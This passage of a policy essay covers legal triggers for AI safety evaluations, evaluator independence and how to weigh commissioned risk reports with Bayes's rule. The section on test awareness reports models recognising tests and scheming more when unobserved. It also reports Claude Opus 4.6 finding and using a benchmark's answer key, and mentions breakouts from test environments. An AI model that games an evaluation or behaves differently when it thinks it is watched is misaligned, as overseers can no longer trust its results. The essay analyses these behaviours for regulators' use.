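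Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that any company could exceed. For cyberattacks they would measure expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the damage each success does. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of one kind a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 2 per cent and changes nothing else, it adds another $100 million. They would then adjust the total for how the model is released, since users can copy and modify a model whose weights are public.

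The inputs to this calculation are very uncertain. One estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the world's annual losses from cybercrime at $500 billion, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. A trigger set at a 1 per cent increase in harm would be $5 billion using the global estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure, a thirtyfold difference that comes from the choice of baseline alone. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound and describe their own settings as illustrative. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number.

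Existing thresholds are often too vague for a regulator to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy at 25 per cent on how well it defined its thresholds in numbers. Even a fairly precise threshold, on AI that speeds up AI research, did not explain how the company would measure it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds little in the Act about what such a test should involve. It is sensible for legislators to leave this open, since a method fixed in law may soon be out of date. An automatic trigger could not be so flexible, because a company has to know what result will stop a release.

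### Who runs the test, and whether the model notices

Outside testers usually work for a developer by invitation or for payment, and either way the developer controls the terms, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. By November, disputes had already arisen over what the evaluators could publish. Researchers who test a model without an invitation risk losing access to it or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

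*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, and that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders test them again, so a legal trigger could apply to a version that nobody uses any more. Governments could compel better access, but in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that British regulators have no power to test a model before its release or to block it.

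Test results could mislead even if the tester were honest and had full access. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) collected evidence that models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. They give a hypothetical case in which a model schemes, or secretly works against its instructions, in 5 per cent of test runs, below a limit of 10 per cent. If its rate of scheming is 20 percentage points higher when nothing suggests a test, the rate in ordinary use is 25 per cent, which exceeds the limit, but the trigger never operates.

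Repeating a test does not show whether a model behaves differently in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference, since a model that behaves well only in tests can have the same average as one that behaves the same everywhere. An evaluator has to compare behaviour in tests and in real use directly. The size of the difference in practice remains uncertain. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark, against under 1 per cent of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that recognising a test does not prove that the model acted differently because of it.

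A dangerous result is usually better evidence than a reassuring one. A breakout from a test environment shows that the model can break out under those conditions, but a model may stay inside only because it has detected the test. High scores can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it, so its score partly measured something other than research.

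Current tests could support a modest rule under which a dangerous result automatically leads to a report to the regulator, a short pause and a second test by somebody else. A safe result would not entitle the developer to release the model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends something similar for a government-led project, with the threshold for reporting well below the one for a pause. Ministers would then decide on any lasting restriction and give their reasons. False alarms would delay harmless models, and companies would be right to complain, but a delay of a few weeks is easier to correct than a permanent ban or an irreversible release.

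### How far a commissioned report should change a reader's mind

Most commissioned studies will neither trigger government action automatically nor oblige the government to give reasons for its response, so their influence will depend on whether people believe them. Readers can use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, to work out how much government commissioning should affect their belief in a study's findings.

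The numbers that follow are hypothetical. A reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk from some AI system is high. A government commissions a study, and if the risk really is high, there is a 90 per cent chance that the author will write an alarming report. The report arrives and is alarming. What the reader should now believe depends on how often the same author would have sounded the alarm if the risk were low:

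P(high | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + f × 0.9)

Here f is the author's rate of false alarms. If f is 60 per cent, the result is 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 14 per cent, and the reader has learned very little. If f is 20 per cent, the result is 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or about 33 per cent, even if the report is worded identically.

| Author | Chance of an alarming report if the risk is high | Chance if the risk is low | Reader's confidence after an alarming report |
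|---|---|---|---|
| Easily alarmed | 90% | 60% | About 14% |
| More discriminating | 90% | 20% | About 33% |
| Known sceptic | 30% | 3% | About 53% |

The sceptic misses most real dangers, but the sceptic's warning is the most persuasive of the three because it is so unlikely to be a false alarm. For the same reason, a report by people who already agreed with the government that hired them should change few minds on either side.

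A standard disclaimer in a commissioned study doesn't change the estimate of the risk, because it is equally likely to appear whether the risk is high or low. The decision to commission a study would count as evidence if officials ordered such studies more often when the danger was real. But they may also order one because a company suggested it, as Gladstone's founders did, or because an election is near.

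A reader can only estimate how often an author raises false alarms. The best place to start is how the client chose the author, including whether the author had already taken a public position and whether anyone else nominated candidates. According to Bommasani, the IPCC balances its authors by region, institution and discipline, which makes it less likely that they all share one bias. The method matters as much, especially whether it could have produced a reassuring answer. Interviews with people who sought out the author because they were worried are unlikely to produce one, but a test with a pass mark set beforehand could.

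A second alarming report, from another author with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, would raise the reader's confidence from 33 to about 69 per cent, but only if the two authors worked independently. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between those two should count for somewhat less than agreement between unconnected groups. A report's reliability depends on how its authors were selected and what method they used, and neither the government's commission nor the disclaimer is enough to establish it.
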